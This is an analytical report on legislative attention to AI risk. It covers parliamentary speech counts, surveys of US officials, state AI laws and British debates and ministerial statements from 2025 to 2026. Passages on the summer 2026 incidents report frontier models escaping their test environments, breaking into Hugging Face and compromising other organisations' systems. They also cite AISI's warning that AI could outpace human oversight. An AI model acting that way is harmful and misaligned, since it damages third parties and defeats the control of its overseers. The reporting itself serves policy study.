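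Most of the responses that speakers suggested (55.2%) were investment in AI or help with adopting it. Regulation or restriction made up 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation for people who lose out 2.3%. When speakers called for regulation, the most common subject was copyright and the protection of creative work and the media.

Chueri and Törnberg found that, after controlling for ideology, country and year, speakers from governing parties were somewhat more likely to call AI an opportunity, while opposition speakers put more emphasis on threats and regulation. This fits the theory that oppositions have a motive to look for faults that governments would rather overlook, although ideology made a bigger difference than being in office.

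These party differences may not apply to long-term security. A conservative who welcomes AI in offices may still fear that someone will use it to make a pathogen, and a left-wing member who wants to protect jobs may see talk of superintelligence as a distraction.

### Looking for long-term dangers in the counts

The speech count and the AI Index's count of proceedings don't separate long-term dangers from other AI topics, so they can't show how often legislators discuss loss of control or catastrophic misuse. A few other projects come closer to measuring this.

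The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global organisation of national parliaments, keeps a list called *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025). It covered 50 countries in August 2025 and 68 by 25 May 2026, though some of that growth may reflect better reporting. The list describes what each parliament did, but each country counts the same in the total regardless of what its parliament did. Australia is included for a Senate inquiry with six public hearings, among other things, and Algeria partly for a committee seminar on AI and cybercrime. China is also included, although government agencies issued its main rules on generative AI. The total can also make EU countries look less active than they are, because the EU's AI Act leaves them less to legislate on.

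The descriptions are better evidence of priorities than the total is. Of the 13 entries from Algeria to Costa Rica, seven mention deepfakes (fake images, video or audio of real people made with AI), and none mentions loss of control. Thirteen countries in alphabetical order are a small sample, and a short summary could easily omit what witnesses told an inquiry. Still, deepfakes have identifiable victims who can complain to their representatives, so "fire alarm" oversight should pick up this kind of harm first.

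*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) describes an MIT project in which researchers scored more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and other government documents from 1 to 3 on how fully each covers 24 types of risk. Good coverage requires several sentences of specific description. The archive behind the project holds most US federal AI laws and regulations enacted or proposed since 2020, and most executive orders on AI, so it could help to compare Congress with the executive on a single risk. But it counts documents, and a bill can describe a risk at length without anyone debating it.

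The closest thing to a count of legislators' own views on long-term risk is *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 post on an online forum. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people can. The author used one AI model to search the web for statements on AI by every member of Congress, and another to score how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about human extinction and how much they focused on China.

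The first model's search turned up no substantial quotes on AI from 151 of the 535 members of Congress. Roughly 20 members, or about 4%, took AGI seriously. The 21 who are named include ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent senator Bernie Sanders. Fourteen of them seemed at least somewhat worried about safety, only four of them Republicans. The other seven, six of them Republicans, were mainly worried about losing an AI race with China.

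The author calls the scores noisy and checked only some of them by hand. A web search also finds more statements from a prominent senator than from a new member of the House. The post covers only public statements, and one commenter who works in politics warned that a member can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

The figures are also old for such a fast-moving subject. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported in September that lawmakers in both parties were floating proposals amid growing concern, after several widely reported cyber incidents, about developers losing control of frontier models. The speech count ended in April and the forum post appeared in January, so neither reflects this change. The number of members who take AGI seriously is probably well above 20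 now.

### Why a mention is not influence

The number of bills proposed can be a poor guide to a legislature's results. Members of Congress proposed 221 AI bills in 2024 but passed very few, while state legislatures passed 131 AI laws that year, according to AI Index figures that Bar-Siman-Tov cites. Congress had far less effect than the states on what companies had to do.

Counts also omit the influence legislators have when officials drop a plan because they fear a hearing. Ministers can make important changes without any parliamentary activity, as they did when they gave the AI Security Institute a new remit.

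The same event may cause both a debate and the policy change that soon follows it. A serious cyberattack would lead to more speeches and more action by ministers, even if ministers ignored the speeches. To show that legislators influenced policy, a researcher has to establish what the executive was planning before the debate, what legislators asked for and what then changed. Counts of parliamentary activity can help researchers choose which cases to study this way.

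### Who leads legislators' attention

Experts or the public can also influence legislators. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied who led the public debate about AI in Sweden. They searched the opinion pages of leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 pieces that mentioned AI. Three native speakers classified by hand the 74 that were really about it.

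Of the 74 pieces, only 11 had a long-term risk as part of their main argument, while 31 dealt with short-term risks such as biased facial recognition and 32 made no central argument about risk. Politicians wrote roughly 14 of the 74 pieces, but none of the 11 on long-term risk. Academics wrote most of those 11, but one mathematician wrote four of them and computer scientists wrote none. Public concern about long-term risk in Sweden therefore depended on very few people.

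Bruinsma and colleagues concluded that academics, not politicians, were leading the debate. That is a fair reading of the opinion pages, but editors choose what to print there, and politicians can also speak elsewhere, including in parliament. The researchers also didn't test whether politicians responded to what academics wrote. They defined long-term risk to include hypothetical scenarios as well as threats to humanity's existence. In 2023, a warning that a model might escape from its test environment and attack another company would have counted as hypothetical, but a model did this in 2026.

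The American political scientist Daniel Schiff did test whether one group's attention follows another's. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress. The basic model compares the two week by week:

*c* = *βp* + *n*

Here *c* is the number of AI tweets from Congress in a week, *p* is the number from the public that week, and *n* is everything else that affects Congress, part of which carries over from one week to the next. If *β* is above zero, Congress tweets more about AI in weeks when the public does.

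The table gives results for AI in general and for three subjects within it. In a "busy week", public tweeting was one standard deviation above average, a common measure of a fairly large rise. The *p*-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong if none existed.

| Subject | Congress's tweets in an average week | Extra tweets in a busy week | Increase | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
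| All AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation and the economy | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics and social effects | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition with other countries | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

When Schiff reversed the model, a busy week in Congress was associated with only 2.4% more public tweets. A second model, used to test whether one group's tweets predicted the other's in later weeks, showed the same general pattern. Schiff concluded that the public leads Congress's attention to AI overall and to its economic aspects, but has no special influence on Congress's attention to AI ethics.

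The conclusion about ethics is weaker than it looks because members of Congress sent only about two tweets a week on the subject, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The estimated increase of 13.1% is smaller than the 20.2% for innovation, but not clearly different. Over the three years, ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, but never rose much above 8% of the public's, so this part of the public probably didn't draw Congress to the subject.

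Schiff warns that the results don't prove causation, because an outside event could have prompted both the public and Congress to tweet in the same week. People who use the hashtag #AI are also unrepresentative of the public, and probably include many who work in the industry or sell its products. The study has no separate category for long-term danger, and Schiff notes that "AI safety" became a prominent theme only later. The useful finding for a campaign group is modest, since a rise in public discussion in 2017–2019 coincided with only one or two more tweets from all of Congress.

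### What lawmakers have told researchers

Two surveys show what American officials thought about AI around the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Neither included members of a national legislature, and both are now weak evidence of current opinion.

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed elected officials of counties, towns and cities for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). They received 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, and went from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

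The officials also became more pessimistic about the long term. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. In 2023, those figures were 22% and 55%. Across the two years, just over half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and most thought their local government was unlikely to have to make such decisions soon.

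The change between the two years is easier to trust than either year's level. With about 500 people in each year, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 6 points, and this one was 18. If the officials who answered were unusually keen on regulation in both years, that bias would largely cancel out in the comparison, unless ChatGPT had changed which officials were willing to answer. Hatz and colleagues also acknowledge that other events that year may have affected opinion.

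State legislators have much more power over AI companies than local officials do. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 of them in December 2021 to follow up an earlier experiment (*How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026). Only 129 offices, about 2%, responded. They were in 44 states, but none were in California or Texas.

Almost two-thirds of the respondents, 65%, thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and the parties didn't differ significantly. They differed more on how to regulate and on particular uses:

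| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to lighter oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |

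None of these questions was about losing control of AI. The closest was on autonomous weapons, where Democrats were more than twice as likely as Republicans to think the risks outweighed the benefits. That gap may reflect views about the military as much as views about AI.

The researchers also asked legislators to rank seven groups by how much lawmakers should listen to them. In both parties, academics and think tanks, which the survey treated as one group, came second on average for ethical and social questions and third for security and economic competitiveness. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did.

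### What a 2% response rate does to an estimate

If the 129 respondents were a random sample, the 65% who wanted regulation to start now would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. But legislators chose for themselves whether to answer, and the margin of error takes no account of that. The true figure for all 7,355 is:

overall share = *r* × *A* + (1 − *r*) × *N*

Here *r* is the response rate, *A* is the share among those who answered and *N* is the share among those who didn't. With *r* at 0.0175, those who didn't answer have more than 98% of the weight. If 65% of them also wanted regulation to start now, the overall share is 65%. If only 40% did, it is just over 40%, and the survey overstates support by almost 25 points. The 129 responses alone are consistent with any overall share from about 1% to 99%.

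Jacobson and colleagues found that the sample closely resembled state legislators as a whole in sex, chamber and length of service, but 65% of respondents were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

The party imbalance is fairly easy to correct by weighting the two parties by their real size, which raises combined support on the formal regulation question from about 48% to 51%. Bias from interest in AI is harder to correct because no official record lists which legislators care about the subject. The invitation was for a survey on AI policy, so legislators who already cared about AI were probably more likely to open it, and they are also more likely to have an opinion on when to regulate it.

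Results for a single party are even less reliable, because the survey included only about 43 Democrats. Even with a random sample, the 67% of them who preferred formal regulation could be off by 14 points. The survey is good evidence that some legislators in both parties wanted AI rules before ChatGPT, but it can't establish how many.

### Lawmakers and the public

Polling research reviewed by Hatz and colleagues also found that majorities of Americans favoured regulating AI and that more were concerned than excited about it. Lawmakers' support for regulation in 2023 was therefore consistent with public opinion. However, people can agree that the government should regulate AI without supporting any particular rule. Schiff cites other polling in which the public supported adopting AI more strongly than regulating it.

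Most parliamentary speeches on AI and work call for faster adoption, while other research has found public support for slowing automation and protecting jobs. This suggests a possible gap between parliaments and voters, but Chueri and Törnberg caution that the studies cover different countries, people and years, so the contrast can't prove that parliaments are ignoring voters. A fair test would require asking legislators and their constituents the same questions in the same month, including how much delay to useful AI they would accept in return for a lower risk of disaster. It would also need to record how many legislators have no settled view, since many members of Congress were silent on AI in January 2026.

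### How AI becomes a party issue

Party loyalty affects whether a law passes and whether it survives a change of government. Jacobson and colleagues combined their survey with a study of four AI regulations that state legislatures passed between 2019 and 2022. They identified four things that can turn AI into a party dispute: how supporters define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area it falls into.

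Idaho's 2019 law shows how much the definition of the problem can matter. It dealt with software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. The Republican sponsor's first version required proof that the software was free of bias, but opponents denied that there was any racial bias to correct. The sponsor then dropped that requirement and argued for transparency alone, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

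The head of a trade group for bail insurers also helped draft the bill and testified for it, because those companies lose business when courts release people without bail. Republicans who might have resisted a new rule for business therefore heard from an established industry that wanted one.

In Illinois, Republican support for regulating AI in hiring depended on the kind of rule. A 2019 law, supported by both parties, required employers to tell job applicants if AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, legislators passed a bill requiring companies that relied only on AI to choose whom to interview to report the race of applicants and hires. A small group of Republicans voted against it, even though it had no means of enforcement.

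Colorado passed one AI law on party lines and another with some Republican votes. The first, in 2021, required insurers to test their systems for discrimination. Insurance companies opposed it, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. The second, in 2022, paused purchases of facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses, both from the security industry, spoke against it.

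The two bills differed in too many ways to show whether academics won over the Republicans. The second bill affected schools and police forces, and the companies that opposed it had less lobbying experience and little support from their own customers. The study also covered only bills that passed, so it couldn't show whether the same approach had failed elsewhere.

Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for the way supporters attach a new issue to whichever existing policy area gives it the best chance. Supporters of a duty to report frontier AI incidents could present it as cybersecurity, consumer protection or competition with China, and each would bring different allies and opponents. If they choose competition with China, for example, members who worry about losing the race may support stronger protection against theft of AI models but oppose anything that slows American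 companies down.

The cases also suggest that disclosure is easier to agree on than outside control. California's SB 53 also kept its disclosure duties but lost its outside audits, though mainly because businesses objected. Jacobson and colleagues warn that such agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which one side accepts disclosure as a first step towards stricter rules and the other accepts it as a way to avoid them. The disagreement emerges when someone proposes the stricter rules, and by then AI companies may be better at lobbying against them.

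## British debates compared with ministers' statements, 2025–2026

From December 2025, members of both Houses of the British Parliament repeatedly asked ministers what they would do about AI that escapes human control. Until summer 2026, ministers gave much the same answer each time, saying that existing regulators should deal with most AI where people use it and that the AI Security Institute (AISI) would study the most advanced models. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon advance faster than people could control it.

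Hansard, Parliament's official record, reports debates almost word for word, so readers can compare requests with ministers' replies. It is good evidence of whether ministers granted a request, but much weaker evidence of their reasons.

### Who chose the subject and what ministers offered

In each exchange below, a member outside the government chose the subject and a junior minister had to reply. None ended in a vote.

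| Date and place | Who chose the subject | Main dangers named | Main remedies requested | What the minister offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025, Westminster Hall (Commons) | Iqbal Mohamed, independent | Loss of control, cyberattacks, biological threats, chatbots, deepfakes, bias | An AI bill; a global ban on superintelligence until it is safe | News of any consultation; a further look at chatbots |
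| 8 January 2026, Lords | Lord Fairfax, Conservative | Extinction, loss of control, dependence on US companies | British and international bans on superintelligence; more power for AISI | Current research on keeping AI controllable; answers by letter |
| 26 January, Lords | Lord Hunt, Labour | Loss of control | Talks with other countries; an ethics commission | News of any consultation |
| 29 January, Lords | Lord Hunt, Labour | Loss of control, biological weapons, military use | An international moratorium; legal powers to test models | News of any proposals |
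| 4 June, Lords | Lord Holmes, Conservative | Unfair hiring, copying of creative work, self-improving AI | A cross-sector AI bill; a law establishing AISI | Funding for AISI; plans from 19 regulators |
| 16 July, Lords | A member of the Lords | "Serious risks from AI", autonomous weapons | A date for AI regulation | Legislation "where we need to" |

Mohamed defined the subject of the December debate narrowly, as AI that could directly harm or kill people. The transcript is on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes Hansard. Twelve backbenchers followed, with about three minutes each. Only one, Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, spent most of the time on losing control of advanced AI. The others talked mainly about matters closer to their constituents' lives, such as voice-cloning scams, homework, sexualised images and novelists' pay. Mark Sewards described an AI copy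 of himself that answered constituents' questions. He shut it down after finding that reading its conversations took more work than the copy saved.

Kanishka Narayan, then a junior science minister, gave the government's reply (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025). His most specific offers were to look further into the quality of chatbots' health advice and standards for AI sign language. On a general AI law, he said the government does not "speculate on legislation". That is a standard ministerial answer before a new session of Parliament, so it doesn't prove that officials had no plan.

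The Lords focused more on long-term security. Lord Fairfax based his question on a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous AI that "may evade human oversight and control". He asked the government to say publicly that superintelligence threatens extinction, to prevent such AI from being built in Britain, and to champion an international ban. Lord Leong, replying for the government, acknowledged that some experts expected AI to match human abilities by 2030 and said ministers were preparing for rapid progress, but he took up none of the three requests, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026).

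Three weeks later, Lord Hunt asked for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Of the ten members who spoke before the minister, five backed a moratorium or ban, and five opposed one or thought it unworkable (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Hunt cited Cold War arms treaties and the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that rivals can reach agreement in bad times. Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, replied that North Korea got nuclear weapons even though they need large, visible facilities, and that a developer could hide work on superintelligence much more easily. Baroness Neville-Jones, another Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term with Donald Trump in the White House.

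Several peers who doubted a moratorium still wanted more than the government was offering. Lord Tarassenko, who sits with no party, expected a moratorium to be unenforceable, but asked ministers to consult on legally requiring companies to give AISI access to their models. Neville-Jones wanted companies to report what they were doing and submit to audits. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, didn't mention a moratorium. She said AISI had tested more than 30 models through close collaboration with companies, and called this the best way to proceed.

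These views did not follow party lines the way speeches on AI and work do. Fairfax, a Conservative, and Lake, whose party is on the left, both wanted a ban. The Labour peer Lord Stevenson asked for an assurance that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

### The government's case for sector regulators

Ministers start from the fact that AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can draft a letter, screen job applicants or help a doctor, and the danger depends largely on how it is used. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Leong told the Lords on 22 January that existing regulators should apply common principles, such as safety, fairness and transparency, to the risks in their own sectors. Ministers call this regulating "at the point of use".

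In December, Narayan gave MPs examples of existing laws that apply to AI: data protection and equality law cover automated decisions about jobs and credit, competition law covers algorithms that collude on prices, and the Online Safety Act covers harmful content. He extended the argument to security in a written answer on 14 January, also on Parallel Parliament. He said that a law on government purchasing can keep out risky suppliers and that other laws protect against chemical and biological incidents.

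In the June debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Lloyd added that sector regulators understand how new companies compete with established ones. The government had written to 19 regulators in January, asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, argued that heavy rules would protect large companies from smaller rivals, because large companies can afford compliance departments.

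The case for leaving AI to existing regulators is good for most products. A medicines regulator knows more about diagnostic tools than a new AI regulator would, and two bodies checking the same tool could give conflicting orders. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, compared regulating AI as a technology to regulating the wheel instead of the car.

But a law that covers a harm may still do little in practice. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and equality lawyer, told Narayan that she knew of no British court cases on the kind of algorithmic bias he said the law prevented. Lord Holmes asked Lloyd what happens in a field that has no competent regulator.

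The approach also leaves a gap before a model is released, when it has no users and therefore no sector. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked Leong on 8 January whether the government was giving developers of general AI "a free pass". Leong replied that AI has several layers, including data, models and infrastructure, and that the government was still working out which to regulate. He personally doubted that one bill could cover everything.

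Ministers said that "most" AI, or "the vast majority", should come under sector regulators. That wording leaves room for a separate law on the few most powerful models. Labour had promised such a law in its 2024 manifesto, but it was missing from the King's Speech, the government's yearly list of planned bills, in May 2026. When Lord Harper, a Conservative, asked Lloyd on 4 June why the government had changed its approach, she repeated the argument about general-purpose technology and expert regulators. That argument explains why Britain might not want one regulator for all AI, but not why the government dropped a law aimed at a handful of frontier developers.

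Leong gave a better argument for waiting in January, when he said that without a shared scientific understanding of AI, governments risk underreacting to threats or "overcorrecting against innovation". The case for the delegation model includes the same concern about writing rules before anyone has seen how dangerous the technology is. This argument is most persuasive when a country can correct its mistakes later.

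Baroness Harding, a Conservative, cited a precedent for deciding earlier. In 1982 the government asked a philosopher, Mary Warnock, to lead an inquiry into human fertilisation and embryo research. Her committee proposed barring researchers from keeping embryos beyond 14 days, at a time when they could keep them alive for only about two. The limit has lasted 40 years. Harding wanted a similar commission for advanced AI, because AISI studies what models can do, not what they should do.

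She asked for one on 8 January, 26 January and 4 June. In the January exchange, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), Lloyd replied that AISI already worked with other institutes on AI's implications for society. The Warnock comparison is limited because most frontier models come from American companies, whereas a British rule could govern British embryo research.

Pressure from members coincided with a change in the law on chatbots. In December, MPs complained that the Online Safety Act might not cover some chatbots. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan told the Commons on 20 May that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. He had been asked whether voluntary commitments on dangerous AI were enough, and on that point he cited existing rules at the point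 of use and AISI's international work.

### After the summer's incidents

After OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had reached the internet and compromised three organisations' systems. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with the company running the tests, not to a deliberate escape, and Meta reported a similar incident.

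These models did harm during testing, before any hospital, bank or school could use them, so the incidents fell into the gap that Clement-Jones had described in January. One existing regulator, which oversees data protection, said it was monitoring the incidents as part of its regular contact with the companies, according to ITPro's *Reports*. But its job is to protect personal data, which is only part of what an out-of-control model could damage.

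A member of Parliament had already asked how AISI would get systematic information about incidents involving autonomous systems in critical infrastructure, such as power and water. In an answer dated 27 March on Parallel Parliament, Narayan pointed to the institute's collaboration with leading developers. That arrangement depends on developers noticing an incident and choosing to share it.

Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote on 4 September to Narayan, who was by then attending Cabinet as AI minister. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether reporting requirements were adequate, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, and how confident the government was in developers' pre-release tests. She set a deadline of 18 September and said she would publish the reply.

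Narayan made a written statement to the Commons on 7 September (HCWS314), a format ministers use to put something on the record without taking questions. Two days later, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham said that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safe, and invited members of all parties to join the discussion. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes a government spokesperson who said that, only the week before, AISI had tested OpenAI's newest model ahead of its release.

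Both facts are consistent with voluntary access, under which one company can grant AISI access while another refuses. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June ministers presented AISI's early access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, as evidence of Britain's strong position. In January, Tarassenko had asked for a legal power that would have made access depend less on a company's goodwill.

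The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each House, published its report on AI the same month. Early in the inquiry, at a hearing in autumn 2025, Lord Alton, then the committee's chair, quoted the scientists Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on existential threats, as he recounts in *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights* (2025). The committee questioned Narayan in February.

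The committee's report mainly covered abuses that people already suffer, including sexualised images of women and girls, discrimination and facial scanning without consent. The committee concluded that British rules focus on those who use AI and give regulators too little power to inspect systems before release. It asked for an AI bill with stricter duties for riskier systems, and for a single independent body that could monitor AI and penalise violations, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*.

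Alex Sobel, who had become chair and had separately introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, said no country's approach to AI was "fit for purpose". TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* quotes him as wanting protections that cover the whole supply chain and life cycle of AI. The government first responded by pointing again to AISI as the best-resourced institute of its kind. It did not accept the bill and rejected a proposed emergency "kill switch".

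By October, Narayan had promised government amendments on serious incidents and near misses, responding to one of Onwurah's questions. On 19 November, Ben Lake led a Commons debate on emerging AI risks. He argued that AI offered economic and scientific benefits but that regulation had fallen behind the development of more powerful systems, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. The prime minister made a similar argument on 30 November.

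### The prime minister's hearing on 30 November

The hearing was Burnham's first before the Liaison Committee. A cyberattack the week before had forced some services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham told MPs that the attack's speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Payments were continuing and there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data. Investigators had not established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

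Burnham then read from a letter that AISI had sent him over the weekend. AISI wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating. AISI was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes the conclusion he read out, in which AISI said it was highly uncertain but believed that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

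The government published the letter that day. Inc. Russia (2026), a business publication, summarises its evidence:

- In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of the company's research tasks. In February the figure was below 1%.
- An average OpenAI researcher directed AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.
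- Companies were using their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments and outside researchers could learn of new abilities late.

The letter warned that danger could come well before full automation. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and mistakes those systems miss could carry over into the next models. Signs of self-improvement might also appear only after it had begun, as UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports.

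AISI also cautioned that shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. It noted that many of its figures came from the developers' own estimates. It was more definite about safety, finding "no reliable evidence" that current techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

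Burnham called for international agreement on four "guardrails", which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

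They would be the basis of his proposed Manchester compact, though he acknowledged that the world could not wait until the G20 summit in November 2027 to act. AISI was to publish proposed standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and offer its expertise to other countries.

Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a review of every department's cyber defences. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government will also propose an amendment committing it to review whether the bill should cover government services.

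Burnham said he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had. He credited Narayan with greatly improving the government's understanding over the previous few months. He told MPs that AI could still be "a major force for good" with the right guardrails.

The hearing changed the government's tone more than its domestic law. The table compares earlier requests with the government's position afterwards.

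| What legislators had asked for | Ministers' answer up to July 2026 | Position after the hearing |
|---|---|---|
| An international ban or moratorium on superintelligence | Work with other countries on principles and testing | A G20 agreement on human control, but no ban |
| Better information about AI incidents | AISI works closely with developers | Incident reporting by developers as an international aim; an incident amendment at home, promised in October |
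| Legal powers to test models | Collaboration is the best way to proceed | Independent checks as an international aim; AISI's evaluations still voluntary |
| An AI bill | No speculation about legislation | A cyber security bill, but no AI bill in Downing Street's account |
| A public ethics commission | AISI already works with other institutes | A committee of ministers |

### Whether Parliament caused the shift

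Ministers' answers on frontier AI hardly changed between December and July, which suggests that the debates alone were not enough to move them. On 3 February, the government said it would "legislate where necessary" but carefully (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 16 July, it said it would still "legislate where we need to" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A series of real incidents and a new prime minister followed between July and the autumn.

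The cyberattack on the benefits department is the most obvious alternative cause. It happened days before the hearing, affected a service that millions of people rely on, and explains the review of departments' defences very well. It explains the warning on self-improving AI less well, since people can attack a government department with today's tools. Burnham had another reason to worry about cyberattacks. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

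AISI's letter matches the rest of what he said much more closely. He read its main conclusion aloud, and the Straits Times cites the letter as the source of his remark that self-improving AI had come much closer. AISI also had new measurements of the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone. It had found that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. But the letter is dated 29 November, the day before the hearing. The government probably didn't devise an international programme and a cabinet committee overnight, so earlier advice from AISI is more likely to have prompted them than the letter itself.

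Burnham had also spoken on 28 November to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to Downing Street, he pressed them on their research, how worried they were and what governments should do. The calls may have strengthened his views, but he must have been concerned already to ask those questions. The guardrails resemble proposals Amodei published in November, which included audits and independent evaluators. They also resemble proposals that peers made in January, so the resemblance can't show where Burnham got the idea.

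Commentators mostly credited events and officials. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the *Financial Times*, which called AI "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office in July. It also cites Tom Ough of the website UnHerd, who wrote that Burnham became "truly exercised" only after the attack and the letter.

The change was less sudden than that account suggests. At a hearing on 8 July, according to a UK Parliament transcript, a committee chair mentioned a report that the new prime minister's team was already worried about a US-centred approach and "unfettered tech boosterism". The Royal Statistical Society's letter to Narayan, *AI policy and the role of statistics in evaluation and regulation* (2026), confirms that he was attending Cabinet by 3 August. Whoever persuaded Burnham to give him that place did so months before the November debate and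 the attack.

The case that Parliament influenced policy is strongest on incident reporting. A member asked in March how AISI would learn of incidents, Onwurah wrote in September to ask whether reporting rules were adequate, and Narayan promised amendments in October. This sequence is consistent with parliamentary influence, but ITPro had already reported in August that the government might consider regulation after the break-ins. The break-ins could therefore have prompted both Onwurah's letter and the policy. Internal papers showing when officials began work on the amendments, and whether they cited her questions, would help settle whether Parliament influenced the decision.

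Members may also have had a slower effect that can't be seen from the timing. They kept reminding ministers of the abandoned manifesto promise, and officials had to prepare an answer each time. When the incidents came, the government already had detailed requests for testing powers, reporting and international talks. Governments in a crisis often adopt ideas that others have already worked out, but none of these exchanges proves that ministers did so here.

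Most likely, the summer's incidents and advice from inside government changed the policy, the attack made it urgent, and Parliament influenced how openly Burnham explained it. When he had to answer questions in public on 30 November, he read out advice that prime ministers usually receive in private. Legislators can now compare what the government does with what its own experts told it. Burnham might have published the letter anyway, so even Parliament's influence on his openness is uncertain.

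### Whose views the debates record

The share of speakers who were worried about AI can't be used to estimate how worried Parliament is as a whole. About 20 of the 650 MPs spoke in the December debate, including the minister. Members who find talk of losing control of AI far-fetched, or who had never thought about it, had little reason to attend. Some sceptics still took part, including Baroness Bennett of the Green Party, who on 8 January doubted that today's kind of AI would reach human-level intelligence and spoke instead about flood warnings and power cuts.

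Counting speeches also overstates how many people took part. In the three short Lords debates, 32 members other than ministers gave 39 speeches, and Clement-Jones spoke in all three debates. Several speakers thanked the campaign group ControlAI for help. The same warnings from MI5, Hinton and Amodei recur across speeches, which may be because the peers had the same briefing.

The House of Lords is unusual because its members don't face elections and many have relevant professional backgrounds, so they can spend time on remote dangers with little political risk. In the elected Commons, a debate called specifically on AI safety shifted towards scams and chatbots. Debates in a legislature with only elected members might be more like those in the Commons.

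Britain also has AISI, which gives ministers expert advice and legislators something specific to ask about. In a country without such a body, legislators might press for its creation before asking for it to have legal powers. In a presidential system, the head of government would not normally have to explain a change of mind to a legislative committee.

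## Bills in London and Washington to restrict the most powerful AI

Legislators in Britain and the United States have also written bills to restrict frontier AI. A bill has to state who must do what, and what happens if they don't, so it shows what its sponsors want more exactly than a speech does. Most bills never pass, so they are weak evidence of what will happen. None of the bills below had become law by early December 2026.

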